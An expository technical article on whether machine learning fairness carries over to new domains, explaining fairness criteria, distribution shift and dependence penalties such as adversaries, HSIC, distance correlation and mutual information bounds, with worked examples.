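# Carrying fairness from one domain to another by separating learned representations from sensitive attributes

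## What does it mean for fairness to carry over to a new domain?

Researchers who work on fairness transfer study whether a machine learning model that treats groups of people alike in one population also does so in another. The groups differ in a sensitive attribute, a characteristic such as race, sex or age across which fairness is required. Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026) point out in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* that most definitions of fairness apply to one fixed body of data. Institutions, however, often use a model in another region or in a later year. One family of remedies penalises the model during training for keeping information about the sensitive attribute in its internal features, in the hope that the resulting fairness will hold elsewhere.

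A dermatology model from Google seemed fair on cases from the service that supplied its training data, but much less fair on cases from another country. In *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022) trained the model on 12,024 cases from a teledermatology service with 17 sites in two US states. The model used a few photographs and some patient information to choose among 26 common skin conditions and a catch-all category. The researchers counted a case as correct if the true condition was among the model's top three choices. On new cases from the same service, the largest accuracy difference between age groups was 1.05 percentage points, so a reviewer could reasonably have called the model fair. On 1,843 cases from Colombia, the largest difference was 12.86 points.

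Models of this kind have two parts. An encoder turns the input X (here, the photographs) into a vector of learned features, the representation Z. A classifier then turns Z into a prediction Ŷ. The label Y is the true outcome (the skin condition), and A is the sensitive attribute (the age group).

A domain is a population or setting with its own joint distribution of inputs, sensitive attributes and labels, a definition also used in the survey *Supervised Algorithmic Fairness in Distribution Shifts* (2024). The source domain supplies the training data, and the target domain is where the model will be used. Any difference between the two distributions is a distribution shift. Schrouff and colleagues found that the Colombian patients were older than the American ones, that some conditions were more or less common among patients of the same age and sex, and that the images themselves differed.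 The source and target can also be the same place at different times. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, give the example of a hospital that trains a model on its 2019 records and still uses it in 2023, after a disease has become more common in only one group.

### Three criteria of fairness

Accuracy differences are easy to grasp, but most of the research uses other criteria. They are simplest to state for a label that is 1 or 0, a prediction that is 1 or 0, and two groups, A = 0 and A = 1. Demographic parity requires equal rates of positive predictions:

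P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)

The fairness gap is the absolute difference between the two groups' rates of positive predictions, and zero is perfectly fair. In an example from Taturyan and colleagues, a model gives positive predictions to 80% of group 0 and 40% of group 1, so the gap is 0.40. They also interpret the gap as the most that a change in group proportions alone can move the overall rate of positive predictions. In this example, that rate falls from 0.80 to 0.40 as the population changes from all group 0 to all group 1.

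Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, objected to demographic parity on two grounds. A lender could satisfy it by accepting qualified applicants from one group and unqualified ones from the other, as long as the percentages matched. It also rules out a perfect predictor whenever the two groups have different base rates, the base rate being the share of a group whose true label is positive. Their alternative, equalised odds, compares people who share the same true label:

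P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y), for y = 1 and for y = 0

With y = 1 this requires equal true positive rates, and with y = 0 equal false positive rates. Their definition of equal opportunity requires only the first. For example, people who would repay a loan should have the same chance of getting one, whichever group they belong to.

The criteria can disagree about the same model, as in this invented example.

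| | Group 0 | Group 1 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.50 | 0.30 | – |
| True positive rate | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| False positive rate | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Rate of positive predictions | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 |

This model satisfies demographic parity and Hardt and colleagues' definition of equal opportunity, but it violates equalised odds. Nearly half of the positive predictions in group 1 are wrong, compared with one in nine in group 0.

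Papers also define the same fairness metric differently. *Transfer of Machine Learning Fairness across Domains* (Schumann, Wang and colleagues, 2019) defines equal opportunity by false positive rates, which gives the same model an equal opportunity gap of 0.20. Its equalised odds gap is the sum of the two error-rate differences, which is also 0.20. *Transferring Fairness under Distribution Shifts via Fair Consistency Regularization* (An, Ding and colleagues, 2022) averages the two differences instead, which would give 0.10. Gaps from different studies can therefore be compared only after checking how each was calculated.

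### The transfer question

Schumann and colleagues put the question of transfer as an inequality. For a given classifier,

target gap ≤ source gap + ε

where ε is an excess that the move to the target may add. Stated this way the inequality is nearly empty, since some ε always makes it true. The substance lies in what sets the excess, and whether anyone can bound it or shrink it before the model goes into use. Their own answer, in brief, is that it depends on how far apart the source and target lie within each group and label.

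Ordinary fairness methods work only on the source gap, and a second case from Schrouff and colleagues shows that the target gap can grow as a result. Their source data covered 17,641 patients in the general intensive care units of one American medical centre, and they trained a model on 80% of these patients to predict which stays would last longer than three days. The target was 10,442 patients in the same centre's two cardiac units. Adjusting the model's predictions to equalise odds across age groups reduced the source gap to about 0.00001, but the gap in the cardiac units rose from 0.05 to 0.16. The excess was at most 0.05 for the uncorrected model and about 0.16 for the corrected one, although the two groups of patients were the same throughout. So the excess depends on the classifier as well as on the two domains, and a step that lowers the source gap can raise it. This correction changed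 finished predictions and not the representation, but the inequality applies however a developer makes the source gap small.

Census data show the same instability on a larger scale. Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021), in *Retiring Adult*, trained models to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, corrected them to demographic parity by race in one US state, and tested them in the other 49. Parity often failed to hold in the other states, and the size of the violation was hard to predict. An and colleagues later found much the same for sex with a model trained on Californian data. A change of year had far less effect than a change of state. Models that Ding and colleagues trained on nationwide data from 2014 lost a little accuracy by 2018, but their demographic parity gap stayed essentially constant. Fairness can therefore carry over to a new domain, and which criterion carries over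 depends on what has changed.

A model can pass the usual external validation, which checks its accuracy at a new site, and still have lost its fairness there. *Generalizability challenges of mortality risk prediction models*, a study of intensive care patients at many US hospitals, found that fairness across racial groups varied between hospitals in a different pattern from accuracy.

### What is known about the target

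What a developer can do about the excess depends first on the data available from the target. At best, the developer has a small labelled sample from the target, with Y and A recorded for each case, and plentiful labelled data from the source. Schumann and colleagues work in this setting. The developer can then estimate every gap directly, but only roughly, because a minority group's false positive rate is calculated only from that group's negative cases, which may be few in a small sample.

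In the target domain, inputs are often available long before outcomes. An and colleagues, like Asiaee and Aryan, assume that a developer has inputs and group memberships from the target but no labels. That is enough to measure the demographic parity gap, which depends only on predictions and group memberships. Equalised odds compares people with the same true outcome, so without labels a developer can estimate it only by making assumptions about how the two domains are related.

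In the hardest setting, no target data is available before deployment. The face-image benchmark *Face4FairShifts* (2025) addresses this setting, with training data from several source domains and a target that is "unseen and inaccessible". Training on several source domains without target data is usually called domain generalisation, while training with some target data, labelled or not, is called domain adaptation. The literature is split about evenly on whether to assume access to target data. Of the 26 methods that *Supervised Algorithmic Fairness in Distribution Shifts* tabulates, 13 use it.

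### How a fair model becomes unfair

It also matters whether the target contains anything the source lacks. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of ten datasets with naturally occurring shifts, describes each population as a weighted mixture of components, such as regions or hospitals. In a subpopulation shift, the source already contains every component of the target, and only the weights change. At the other extreme, the source contains none of the target's components, as when a model trained at some hospitals is used at others.

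An and colleagues make a similar distinction but define it slightly differently. They assume that the data is generated by a few underlying factors, namely the label, the sensitive attribute, and "nuisance" factors, such as imaging equipment, that have no bearing on the right answer. A domain shift occurs when a nuisance factor takes a value in the target that never occurs in the source. Real cases often mix the two kinds of shift. For example, one of the WILDS datasets tests models on satellite images from familiar regions but from later years than any in the training data. A component can also be present in the source but so rare that it is effectively new.

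A change of proportions is enough to turn a fair model into an unfair one. Suppose a hospital uses two scanners, and consider only patients who have the disease. On images from the old scanner the model detects the disease in 90% of patients in both groups, a gap of 0. On images from the new scanner it detects 90% in group 0 and 70% in group 1, a gap of 0.20. If the source hospital takes 90% of its images on the old scanner and the target hospital takes 10%, the gaps in the true positive rate are:

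source: 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.02

target: 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 0.20 = 0.18

Both hospitals use the same model, which gives the same output for any given image. An and colleagues make this argument in general form, writing the gap in each domain as an average of the gaps at each value of the factor, weighted by how common that value is. Domain shift is the limiting case. If the source hospital has only the old scanner and the target only the new one, the gap goes from 0 to 0.20, and no test on source data could have revealed it. Under subpopulation shift, the source data contain evidence of the weakness, because a tenth of the images come from the new scanner. A developer would find it by measuring the gap for each scanner separately, provided someone had recorded which scanner took each image.

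The arithmetic assumes that images from a given scanner look alike in both hospitals and that, among patients with the same label, the choice of scanner is unrelated to group. If the second assumption fails, a model that is fair on each scanner can be unfair overall. Suppose the model detects 90% of cases on the old scanner and 70% on the new one, equally for both groups. If 90% of group 0 but only 10% of group 1 go to the old scanner, the overall detection rates are 0.88 and 0.72, a gap of 0.16 even though the gap on each scanner is zero.

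The weighted average also requires that the gaps all run in the same direction. If one scanner disadvantages group 1 by 0.10 and the other disadvantages group 0 by 0.10, an even mixture has a gap of 0, so the model looks fair in the source even though it is unfair on both scanners. In a 90/10 mixture in the target, the gap is 0.08. The main text of An and colleagues' paper averages the gaps as if they could not cancel, but the proof in the appendix keeps the signs and takes the absolute value only at the end. That proof also assumes that the underlying factors are independent of one another, which excludes the unequal use of scanners just described.

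Under these assumptions, they prove that a model with no gap at any value of the shifting factor stays fair under subpopulation shift. They tested this on computer-generated images of coloured objects, with shape as the label, colour as the sensitive attribute and size as the nuisance factor. A model trained for fairness on the source stayed accurate and fair when the target merely had more large objects. When the source had only small objects and the target only large ones, it lost both accuracy and fairness. The experiment illustrates the difference between the two kinds of shift, but the images are artificial and satisfy the assumptions by design, so it doesn't show how often real shifts are subpopulation shifts.

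### Separating the representation from the attribute

Even when the sensitive attribute A is left out of the input, a model can often predict it from other features, as Hardt and colleagues note. A photograph of skin, for example, carries information about age. Fair representation learning therefore constrains the representation Z. A dependence penalty is a term in the training loss that grows with the statistical dependence between Z and A, so the encoder learns to keep that dependence low while still predicting Y.

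If Z is independent of A in the source domain, its distribution is the same in both groups, so any classifier that takes only Z as input produces positive predictions at the same rate in each. This is demographic parity. Equalised odds instead requires Z to be independent of A among people with the same label. Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) describe both conditions in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*.

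A change of domain is central to the case for these methods. A penalty has something to remove only if an unconstrained model would use information about A. In that case, the information helps predict Y in the source domain, and discarding it loses predictive information on any data with the same distribution. The penalty can avoid this loss only if the target domain differs from the source, for instance because a link between skin pigmentation and diagnosis in the training data is an accident of data collection.

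However, Z and A are independent under the source distribution, and this may not hold under the target distribution. The encoder is fixed once training ends, and its representations of new inputs can again differ between groups. The hope is that an encoder that discards A in the source will also discard it in the target. But training on images from the old scanner does not teach the encoder to discard signs of group membership that appear only in images from the new one.

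## How does a training penalty separate a representation from a sensitive attribute?

The dependence penalty enters the training loss as a weighted term:

total loss = task loss + λ × dependence(Z, A)

The task loss is high when the classifier's predictions are far from the true labels. The dependence term is a number calculated from the training data, ideally zero when Z and A are independent and positive otherwise. The weight λ sets how much predictive accuracy the developer will give up for less dependence. An encoder that maps every input to the same vector would minimize the dependence term but be useless for prediction, so the task loss is still needed. In *Deep Fair Learning*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) also subtract a third term, the dependence between Z and the label Y, to encourage the encoder to keep information about Y.

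Training runs on small random batches. Suppose a batch holds the records of 64 patients. The encoder computes 64 vectors, and the classifier turns them into 64 predictions. The training program calculates the task loss from the predictions and labels, and the dependence term from the 64 pairs of representation and group. It then adjusts every weight in the two networks slightly, in the direction that lowers the total. The classifier's weights affect only the task loss, so the classifier simply learns to predict Y. The encoder's weights affect both terms:

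change in encoder weights = −η × (gradient of task loss + λ × gradient of dependence)

Here η is a small step size. The program repeats this for thousands of batches. The finished model takes only X as input, so the developer needs A for the training records but not for the people the model later assesses.

### From independence to equal rates

Overall independence of Z and A gives demographic parity, and independence within each label gives equalised odds. The reason is the same in both cases. A classifier that receives only Z gives a positive prediction whenever Z falls in some region R of the space of possible vectors. Among people in group a with label y, its rate of positive predictions is therefore

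P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a, Y = y) = P(Z in R | A = a, Y = y)

If Z and A are independent among people with that label, the right-hand side is the same for every group, whatever the region.

The two conditions conflict when base rates differ. For example, a representation may be independent of A within each label, and a classifier using it may have a true positive rate of 0.80 and a false positive rate of 0.10 in both groups. If the base rates are 0.50 and 0.30, the rates of positive predictions are 0.45 and 0.31, a demographic parity gap of 0.14. A penalty on the overall dependence between Z and A would push the encoder away from this representation, even though the classifier's error rates are already equal across groups. The developer therefore has to choose the criterion before training.

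To pursue equalised odds, the program sorts each batch by label, estimates the dependence within each label and takes a weighted average of the results. Shi and colleagues use an estimator that needs at least four cases, and they weight each label by the number of ways of choosing four cases from it. In a batch of 64 with 6 positive cases, the weights are 15 for the positives and 424,270 for the negatives, so nearly all of the penalty goes towards equalising false positive rates. This suits a rare disease poorly, because missed cases are often the greater worry. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their weighting gives a weak guarantee for rare labels. Equal weights protect rare labels better, but the error bound for equal weights grows sharply when any label is rare.

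### Covariance, and a case it misses

The simplest measure of dependence is covariance. For one coordinate of Z and a group coded 0 or 1, the penalty on a batch of n cases is

| Σᵢ (zᵢ − z̄)(aᵢ − ā) |

where z̄ and ā are the batch averages. The program adds this up over all coordinates. Zhu and Wang (2022), in *Learning Fair Models without Sensitive Attributes*, used a penalty of this form, though they applied it to the model's predictions and not to Z. Dividing by the two standard deviations gives the correlation, which does not change if the encoder rescales Z. Both are very cheap, since they need only a single pass through the batch.

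Covariance penalties detect only linear relationships. Suppose Z is a single number that takes the values −1, 0 and 1 with equal probability, and A is 1 when Z is not 0 and 0 otherwise. The average of Z is 0, and the average of Z × A is (−1 + 0 + 1)/3 = 0, so the covariance is zero even though Z determines A. A classifier that gives a positive prediction when Z is above 0.5 would accept half of group 1 and nobody from group 0, a demographic parity gap of 0.5. If it used the absolute value of Z instead, the gap would be 1. The covariance penalty would be zero in both cases.

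### An adversary with reversed gradients

A developer can also let a second network look for the dependence. This network, the adversary, learns to predict A from Z, and the encoder learns to make it fail. If L_adv is the adversary's cross-entropy loss, the training program changes the adversary's weights to lower L_adv and changes the encoder's weights to lower

task loss − λ × L_adv

Gradient reversal is a convenient way to train the encoder and the adversary against each other. A layer between them leaves the representation Z unchanged in the forward pass and multiplies the gradient by −λ in the backward pass. The gradient that improves the adversary therefore pushes the encoder to make the adversary worse. Yaroslav Ganin and Victor Lempitsky introduced the method in 2015 to make domains hard to tell apart. Others later applied adversaries to sensitive attributes, as in LAFTR, a 2018 method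 for learning representations that other people will reuse.

In *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability*, Paul, Ferrari and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict the age of mice from gene activity, while an adversary tried to predict each animal's sex and each sample's tissue, sequencing platform and source dataset. Each training step used a batch of 64 samples. It updated the adversary five times with the encoder held fixed, then updated the encoder twice with the adversary held fixed and its gradient reversed, and ended with an update to improve the age prediction. The adversary received more updates because a weak adversary would miss information that Z still contains.

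An adversary needs no formula for dependence and can find complicated patterns, but it adds a second network and makes training less stable. One reason is that the adversary's loss can be high even when Z still contains information about the sensitive attribute. An adversary that predicts the wrong group every time has a very high loss, but reversing its predictions would identify every group correctly. The adversary can learn this reversal in its next updates, and the encoder then has to change again. Results can also vary between runs. Shkabrii, Beer and colleagues (2026), in *FairSplit*, ran an adversarial method five times on Adult, a census dataset with income as the label and sex as the sensitive attribute. The average demographic parity gap was 6.1 percentage points, with a spread of 5.7 points between runs.

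### Comparing groups with kernels

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) avoids the contest by comparing the groups directly. It uses a kernel, a function k(z, z′) that measures how similar two vectors are. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖z − z′‖²/2σ²), which is 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth σ sets how quickly it falls. For two groups,

MMD² = average similarity within group 0 + average similarity within group 1 − 2 × average similarity between the groups

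If the two groups have the same distribution of Z, the three averages are equal and the result is zero. With a Gaussian kernel and unlimited data, a result of zero also means that the two distributions are the same. In the example, with σ = 1, MMD² is 0.35. The program compares every pair of cases, so the computation grows with the square of the batch size, but a batch of 64 has only 4,096 pairs.

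When the groups lie far apart, the similarity between them is close to zero and barely changes as they move, so MMD provides little gradient when it is most needed. *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (2025) uses the same three averages but takes the logarithm of each before combining them. The between-group term then keeps growing as the groups move apart, though the penalty still depends on the bandwidth.

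MMD compares two groups at a time. The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) extends the idea to any kind of A by giving the attribute a kernel of its own. For a batch of n cases,

HSIC = trace(K H L H) / (n − 1)²

K is the n-by-n table of similarities between representations, L is the same kind of table for the attribute, and H subtracts the row and column averages. HSIC is large when pairs of people who are similar in Z also tend to be similar in A. With Gaussian kernels for both Z and A, its population value is zero only if Z and A are independent. A finite batch gives a small positive value even when they are independent, so part of the penalty comes from sampling noise.

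For the example, let two people have similarity 1 in A if they belong to the same group and 0 otherwise. With a Gaussian kernel on Z, the population value works out as

HSIC = (4/81) × (3 − 4e^(−1/2σ²) + e^(−2/σ²))

With σ = 1 this is 0.035, so HSIC detects the dependence that covariance missed. With σ = 10 it is 0.000007, although Z still determines A exactly. Raising the bandwidth tenfold has the same effect as shrinking Z tenfold. If the bandwidth is fixed, an encoder can therefore lower the penalty by making its outputs smaller, and the classifier can compensate with larger weights. Setting the bandwidth from the typical distances in each batch, or normalising Z, prevents this.

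Lian, Hu and colleagues criticise HSIC in *Fair Domain Generalization* for being sensitive to the kernel and its settings. Shkabrii and colleagues, who use HSIC in their own method, found stable results across several smooth kernels and a range of bandwidths. Both can be true, because a method can tolerate moderate changes in bandwidth and still fail at extreme ones.

The kernel also affects what a guarantee means. Shkabrii and colleagues train with a Gaussian kernel, but their theorem uses linear kernels, which measure only covariance. The theorem bounds the difference between the groups' average raw scores, before the model turns scores into decisions. In the example, the HSIC with linear kernels is zero, so a linear classifier's average scores are equal for the two groups, but the threshold at 0.5 produces a gap of 0.5 in the decisions.

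### Distance correlation

Distance correlation needs no bandwidth. It works with distances between pairs of people, and starts from the squared distance covariance:

dCov² = E[|Z − Z′| |A − A′|] + E|Z − Z′| × E|A − A′| − 2E[|Z − Z′| |A − A″|]

Here (Z, A), (Z′, A′) and (Z″, A″) come from three people drawn independently. Shi and colleagues use this quantity as their penalty and note that it is zero exactly when Z and A are independent.

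In the example, there are nine equally likely pairs of values for Z and Z′. Four of them consist of 0 and a non-zero value, and these pairs differ by 1 in both Z and A. In the other five, the two people belong to the same group. The first expectation is therefore 4/9. The average distance in Z is 8/9 and the average distance in A is 4/9. For the last term, fix the first person and multiply that person's average distance from everyone else in Z by the same average in A. The products for Z = −1, 0 and 1 are 1/3, 4/9 and 1/3, with a mean of 10/27. So

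dCov² = 4/9 + (8/9 × 4/9) − (2 × 10/27) = 8/81 ≈ 0.10

The same formula gives 40/81 for Z with itself and 16/81 for A with itself. Dividing the value for Z and A by √(40/81 × 16/81) gives 0.32. Its square root, 0.56, is the distance correlation, which runs from 0 to 1 and, unlike distance covariance, does not change when the encoder shrinks Z.

Distance correlation is closely related to HSIC, with distances in place of a Gaussian kernel, so it also has problems with small batches. Its computation again grows quadratically with the batch size. In a comparison by Lian and colleagues on unseen domains, it did slightly better than HSIC and far better than the mutual information estimator MINE.

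### Mutual information and the direction of a bound

Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

I(Z; A) = E[log P(Z, A) / (P(Z) P(A))]

Mutual information is zero only when Z and A are independent, and rescaling Z does not change it. In the example, Z determines A, so the mutual information equals the whole uncertainty in A, which is 0.64 with natural logarithms. But calculating it requires the probability distribution of Z, which nobody knows when Z is a vector of hundreds of numbers.

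MINE, short for mutual information neural estimation, replaces the unknown distribution with a trained network T that gives each pair of z and a a score. For any function T,

I(Z; A) ≥ E[T(Z, A)] − log E[e^T(Z, A′)]

where A′ is the attribute of a different person, drawn at random. Training T to make the right-hand side as large as possible gives the estimate. Zhu and Wang added such an estimate to their loss as a quantity to minimise, to keep two parts of a learned representation apart.

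However, the inequality gives only a lower bound, and Lian and colleagues object that minimising a lower bound does not guarantee that the mutual information itself is small. In the example, if T can only take the form w×z×a + b×z + c×a, the right-hand side never rises above zero, whatever the values of w, b and c, so the estimate is 0 while the true value is 0.64. A more flexible T could close the gap, but the developer cannot tell from a low estimate whether Z contains little information about the sensitive attribute or T is poor at finding it.

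An adversary has the same limitation, because the entropy of A minus the adversary's cross-entropy loss is also a lower bound on I(Z; A). It equals the mutual information only if the adversary is the best possible predictor of A from Z.

An upper bound would give the guarantee that is missing, because if the bound is small the mutual information must be small too. CLUB, the contrastive log-ratio upper bound, has this form:

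I(Z; A) ≤ E[log P(A | Z)] − E[log P(A′ | Z)]

The first average uses each person's own attribute, and the second uses another person's. The inequality holds for the true probability P(A | Z), but in practice a trained classifier has to estimate it, and a poor classifier can break the guarantee. Logistic regression on the example finds no slope and gives everyone the same probability of belonging to group 1, so the two averages are equal and the supposed upper bound is 0. With the true probabilities the bound is infinite, because P(A = 1 | Z = 0) is zero and the logarithm goes to minus infinity there. CLUB gives the penalty a bound in the right direction, but the developer still depends on a second model, and the bound may be very loose.

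*MIFair* (Monnier, George and colleagues, 2026) avoids bounds by applying mutual information to the predictions rather than to Z. A prediction takes only a few values, so the program can estimate every probability in the formula by counting cases in the batch, weighted by the model's predicted probabilities. This takes little computation and needs no second network. However, it controls only the outputs of one classifier, and Z may still contain a lot of information about A.

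### The Wasserstein dependency measure

Another way around the density problem is to measure how far apart two distributions are in terms of distance moved. Leteno, Perrot and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Text Classification via Transferable Representations*, compare the actual joint distribution of two variables with the distribution they would have if they were independent:

I_W(Z, A) = W₁(P(Z, A), P(Z) P(A))

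The Wasserstein distance W₁ is the least total work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the amount of probability moved times the distance it moves. In the example, 4/9 of the probability has to move a distance of 1, so I_W is 0.44.

An equivalent definition of I_W is easier to use for large representations. It is the largest difference between the averages of a function f under the two distributions, over all functions whose slope is at most 1. In practice, estimating this difference usually requires a second network again to approximate f, and the result is another lower bound because that network may not find the best f. I_W also shrinks when the encoder shrinks Z. If Z in the example takes the values −0.01, 0 and 0.01, I_W falls to 0.0044.

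Leteno and colleagues chose it partly because the number of samples needed for a reliable lower bound on mutual information grows exponentially with the mutual information. This matters little for a single attribute with two groups, where the mutual information cannot exceed log 2, or about 0.69. It is more serious in their setting, where both variables are vectors. They train another network to predict the group, and penalise the dependence between Z and that network's internal features rather than between Z and the recorded group. Lian and colleagues do much the same with distance correlation because, they argue, a bare group label ignores similarities between people. The quality of the second network limits the result, because if its features capture only part of what distinguishes the groups, the encoder can remove that part and keep the rest.

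### Small groups and small batches

Most of these measures give small groups little weight. For two groups with shares p and q, HSIC with the same-group kernel used above equals 2p²q² × MMD². The factor p²q² falls from 0.0625 when the groups are equal in size to 0.0081 when one group makes up 10% of the data, so the same difference between the groups adds only about an eighth as much to the penalty.

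The theoretical guarantees weaken in the same way. Shi and colleagues prove that, for a family of smooth classifiers, the difference between two groups' average outputs is at most

(M / 2pq) × dCov(Z, A)

where M measures how sharply the classifier responds to changes in Z. The factor 1/2pq is 2 for equal groups, 5.6 for a 10% minority and 10.5 for a 5% minority. Shkabrii and colleagues have a similar factor in their bound, but their results held up better than it suggests. On COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants, they formed four groups by sex and age, the smallest of which made up 5% of the data. Their method reduced the largest demographic parity gap between any two groups from 35.2 to 16.8 points.

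A more practical problem is that small batches can miss a group entirely. With a 5% minority, about 1 in 27 random batches of 64 people contains nobody from that group. The shortage is much worse for equalised odds. If 10% of people in each group have a positive label, about 73% of batches contain no positive case from the minority, so the program cannot estimate that group's part of the penalty. Monnier and colleagues therefore insist on batches large enough to include every subgroup.

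Drawing more people from the small group also helps. It doesn't change the distribution of Z within each group, so the condition for demographic parity stays the same. Selecting people by label as well as group does change that distribution, and then only a penalty applied within each label keeps its intended meaning.

### Ages, incomes and combinations of attributes

Some sensitive attributes, such as age or income, are continuous. A developer can divide ages into bands, but Kong, Kim and Kim (2025) warn in *Fair Representation Learning for Continuous Sensitive Attributes* that the choice of bands can strongly affect the result. Without bands, a dataset may contain at most one person of any exact age, which is too few to estimate a distribution. To estimate the distribution of Z at age 40, their method therefore uses everyone in the dataset but gives more weight to people close to 40. It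 then uses MMD to measure the distance between this distribution and the overall distribution of Z, and averages the distances over all ages. The weighting adds a second bandwidth, for age. HSIC and distance covariance can also use ages without bands, because they need only a similarity or distance between two people's ages.

The obvious way to handle several attributes is to use one penalty for each. Elhabebe, El-Baz and Liu (2026), in *FairEnc*, trained a model to detect glaucoma from eye images and clinical notes while reducing its dependence on race, gender, ethnicity and language at the same time. For the images, they combined several adversaries with a mutual information penalty.

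However, separate penalties for each attribute can miss combinations of attributes. Suppose half of the people are women, half are over 50, and the two are unrelated. Let Z be 1 for women over 50 and men under 50, and 0 for everyone else. Z is independent of sex and independent of age group, so both penalties are zero. Yet a classifier that uses Z could accept every woman over 50 and reject every woman under 50. To rule this out, the penalty has to treat each combination as a separate group, as Monnier and colleagues do. This multiplies the number of groups, and some become tiny. In the face dataset they use, one combination of two attributes has hundreds of times as many images as another.

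### Choosing λ

No value of λ carries over from one measure to another. In the example, the distance correlation is 0.56 and the HSIC is 0.035, so the same λ would put very different pressure on the encoder. Developers usually train with a range of values and choose among the results. Shkabrii and colleagues report the setting with the smallest demographic parity gap among those that keep at least 95% of the unpenalised model's average precision, a measure of how well the model ranks positive cases above negative ones. Lian and colleagues avoid repeated training by giving λ to the network as an extra input. They train once on many values of λ and can then test the same network at 100 settings, comparing accuracy with fairness at each.

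The 95% threshold is a convention, and how much fairness it allows depends on the data. For a binary label, the two groups' error rates must add up to at least the difference in their base rates minus the demographic parity gap. Shkabrii and colleagues tested their method on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, using "attractive" as the label and gender as the sensitive attribute, for which the base rates differ by 40 points. Training reduced the gap from 52.8 to 18.3 points, so the two error rates must now add up to at least 21.7 points, however good the encoder is. Average precision fell from 84.5 to 80.4. In a separate experiment that changed only the difference in base rates, increasing it from 5 to 45 points raised the loss of average precision from 0.9 to 6.7 points. This limit does not apply to equalised odds, which a perfect predictor satisfies.

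A larger λ does not always produce a fairer model. In the mouse study, Paul and colleagues tried values of 0, 0.5, 1, 5, 20 and 50. On a dataset with several tissues, moderate values made the age errors more even across tissues, but excessive values could make them less even, apparently because the encoder had also discarded information about age.

### What a probe can still find

A low penalty or a failing adversary is only indirect evidence that A has been removed from Z. A probe is a more direct test. The developer freezes the encoder, trains a new classifier to predict A from Z, and tests it on unseen cases. Plain accuracy can mislead here, because if one group makes up 90% of the data, a classifier that always predicts that group is right 90% of the time. Balanced accuracy avoids this problem by averaging the success rates for each group.

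Paul and colleagues ran this test on their mouse data. They held out each of three datasets in turn, trained on the others, and represented each sample by 60 numbers. Without the adversarial term, the adversary's loss fell sharply, so the attributes were easy to predict from Z. Adding the term made the loss rise and then level off, and the correlation between predicted and true attributes declined, so training had worked by the adversary's own measure. They then fitted logistic regression to the finished representations to predict sex, tissue, platform and dataset, and compared its balanced accuracy with the chance level, which they found by shuffling the attribute labels. The regression still recovered considerable information about the attributes. Its accuracy mostly fell as the adversarial strength rose, though not steadily, and stayed above chance even at high strengths. Yanai Elazar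 and Yoav Goldberg had reported the same problem for text in 2018.

Paul and colleagues suggest two causes, an adversary with too little capacity and a correlation between the attributes and age. The second is plausible. If one dataset contains mostly old mice, a representation that predicts age well must also contain information about the dataset. Limited capacity is harder to accept as the main explanation, because the probe was a linear model and the adversary was a network with several layers. A likelier reason is that the adversary had only five updates before the encoder changed again, while the probe could train to completion on a fixed representation. The choice of the final model may also have contributed, since they kept the version with the lowest error in predicting age, regardless of how much information it held about the other attributes.

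A probe can fail to predict the sensitive attribute even when the representation reveals it, just as an adversary can. In the example with −1, 0 and 1, logistic regression assigns everyone to group 1, so its balanced accuracy is 0.5, the same as chance. Adding the square of Z as an input raises the balanced accuracy to 1. A careful test therefore includes flexible probes as well as linear ones.

A representation can leak the sensitive attribute without making predictions unfair, because a classifier may not use the information that a probe can extract. Shkabrii and colleagues divide the representation into a part that the classifier uses and a part that absorbs information about the attribute. On CelebA, an HSIC penalty on the whole representation halved the demographic parity gap to 26.6 points, and dividing the representation reduced it to 18.3. A non-linear probe could still recover the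 sensitive attribute from the part that the classifier used. The linear classifier in that experiment made limited use of this information, but a different classifier trained on the same representation might use more of it.

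## Does a representation stay fair when it is reused for a new task?

Often one organisation trains an encoder and others build on it. A health insurer might train an encoder to predict hospital admissions, then sell the representations to a firm that wants to predict diabetes claims for the same patients. Only the label changes, from Y to Y′. *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (Madras, Creager and colleagues, 2018) would call the insurer the data owner and the firm the vendor. The owner may not know what the vendor will predict, and wants representations that even a vendor trying to discriminate could not use unfairly.

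### A limit on every later classifier

For demographic parity, such representations are possible in principle. If a classifier computes its prediction Ŷ from Z alone, the data processing inequality holds:

I(Ŷ; A) ≤ I(Z; A)

The proof writes the information that Z and Ŷ together contain about A in two ways:

I(Z; A) + I(Ŷ; A | Z) = I(Ŷ; A) + I(Z; A | Ŷ)

Given Z, the prediction adds no information about A, so the second term on the left is zero. The last term on the right cannot be negative, so the inequality follows. The argument does not depend on the label, so the limit applies to every new label and every classifier, including one trained to predict A itself. The limit no longer applies if the vendor also supplies A, or other data about the same people, to the classifier.

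A limit on information is also a limit on the fairness gap. Let π be the share of people in group 1 and Δ the demographic parity gap of a binary prediction. Group 1's rate of positive predictions differs from the overall rate by (1 − π)Δ, and group 0's by πΔ. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result that relates information to differences in probability, then gives

I(Z; A) ≥ 2π(1 − π)Δ²

With two groups of equal size, the mutual information between Z and A can be at most 0.69, but even a value of 0.02 permits a gap of 0.20. The permitted gap is proportional to the square root of the mutual information, so halving the gap requires cutting the information to a quarter.

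Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference*, examine a bound of this kind that Gupta and colleagues derived in 2021:

I(Z; A) ≥ ψ(Δ), where ψ(Δ) = (1 − π) f(πΔ) + π f((1 − π)Δ)

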